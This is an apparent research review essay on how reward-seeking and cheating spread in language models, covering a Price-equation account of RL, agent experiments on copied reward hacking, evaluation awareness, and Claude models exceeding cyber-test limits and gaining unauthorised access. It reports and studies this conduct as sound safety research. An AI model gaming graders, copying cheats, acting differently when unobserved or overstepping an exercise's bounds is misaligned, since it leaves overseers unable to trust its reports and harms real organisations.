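Reinforcement learning can spread a trait that nobody meant to reward, much as natural selection can. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such traits with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, this is

change in a trait's frequency = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward.

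Suppose a model considers its grader in 20 of 100 attempts at a task, and succeeds in 60% of those attempts and 50% of the others, for an average of 52%. If training copied attempts in proportion to their success, the share of attempts in which the model considers its grader would rise by the covariance, 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016, divided by 0.52, or about three percentage points. That share would be 23% after one round and just over half after eight. In a simple simulation, traits that were not part of the reward function became more common when they correlated with success and less common when they correlated with failure, but a trait that never appeared in any attempt could not spread.

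Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a fuller account using trait selection decomposition, a framework that measures which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

Varied training can favor the habit of working out what the grader wants. A trick that works on only one kind of task can be reinforced 1,000 times if all 1,000 rounds of training use that kind of task, but only ten times if the rounds are spread evenly over 100 kinds. Working out what the grader wants can be useful in all 1,000 rounds either way. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which enough variety in the training allows reward-seeking reasoning to dominate by the end even when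 it is very rare at the start.

However, doing what the developers intend is also a general strategy, and it earns reward wherever the graders are accurate. A variety of tasks should therefore favour it over narrow tricks too. Reward-seeking has an advantage over it only on tasks where graders make mistakes, so grading quality may matter as much as task variety.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

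An AI system's conduct can also depend on what it sees others get away with. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, copies of language models that carry out tasks with little human direction. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code merely to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

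Among agents based on one OpenAI model, 7% broke this rule when working alone. When agents could read a record of their teammates' work, 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in an older OpenAI model and from 17% to 58% in a newer one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model cheats less may depend on the task.

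Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat the label as permission. When the record also mentioned that an audit had later overturned the approval, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Even among agents working alone, with no teammate to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when they read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

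Approval can't be the whole explanation, because many agents copied cheats that had failed to win it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. The agents may also have learned from the record how to cheat, whereas people already know how to cross on red. This could be why the effect is so much larger than in Gächter's traffic-light task, where one rule-breaker in a group lowered obedience by about eight points.

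Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. None of the work was labelled. Over the next three rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

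It is less clear how long the habit lasts. In another experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of these agents, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had never seen an accepted cheat. In the networks, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

These experiments varied what agents saw of others, not whether anyone could see the agents. They are closer to research on anonymous crowds, whose members tend to follow local norms, than to research on audiences. But they show that a model's good behaviour when it works alone is poor evidence that it has internalised a norm.

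### Being watched or playing a game?

A model that recognises a test may infer that someone will check its conduct. It may also infer that the situation is artificial and nothing it does will affect anybody. These two inferences can push its behaviour in opposite directions:

| | The model takes the situation to be real | The model takes the situation to be artificial |
|---|---|---|
| It expects someone to check | Careful, whatever its motives | It does what the exercise seems to call for |
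| It expects nobody to check | Shows whether its good conduct depends on an audience | Reveals little about either |

Counting how often models mention a test does not by itself distinguish between the columns. A model that breaks a fictional promise in what it believes is a puzzle is also not necessarily dishonest, just as a poker player is not dishonest for bluffing.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents from that year in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. If Claude believed the testers, that belief made its conduct more harmful. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found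 no other case as serious, so such incidents are rare.

In another test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately provided internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether they did so because of improved training or because they recognised that they were in a test.

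The promise experiment partly avoids this difficulty. Both copies of o3 faced the same artificial scenario, so artificiality alone can't explain why one broke its promise 87% of the time and the other 9%. But it may still have contributed. In one transcript, the model reasoned about whether this was a test and how a grader would mark it before deciding to break its promise. If it took the scenario for an exercise, it may have looked to the grader to work out its purpose. The experiment therefore shows that the model's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader, but it doesn't show how often the model would deceive a supervisor it took to be real.

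To settle the question, researchers would have to change a model's belief that someone will check its conduct without changing its belief that the consequences are real. Training the model on invented documents might do this, although a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs.

### How far can developers rule it out?

Developers usually judge a model's character by tests, which a reward-seeking model could do well on. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game them. More training may not solve the problem. Højmark and his colleagues cite preliminary evidence that training against misconduct carried over to new situations less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists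 as a limitation of its analysis that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

That report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers thought the conclusion was probably right, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

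The reviewers based their fairly brief review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but removed nothing. Some examples withheld from the public version made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limited capability becomes a weaker reason for confidence as models improve, and it does not answer the pessimist's argument about an AGI too powerful for people to catch.
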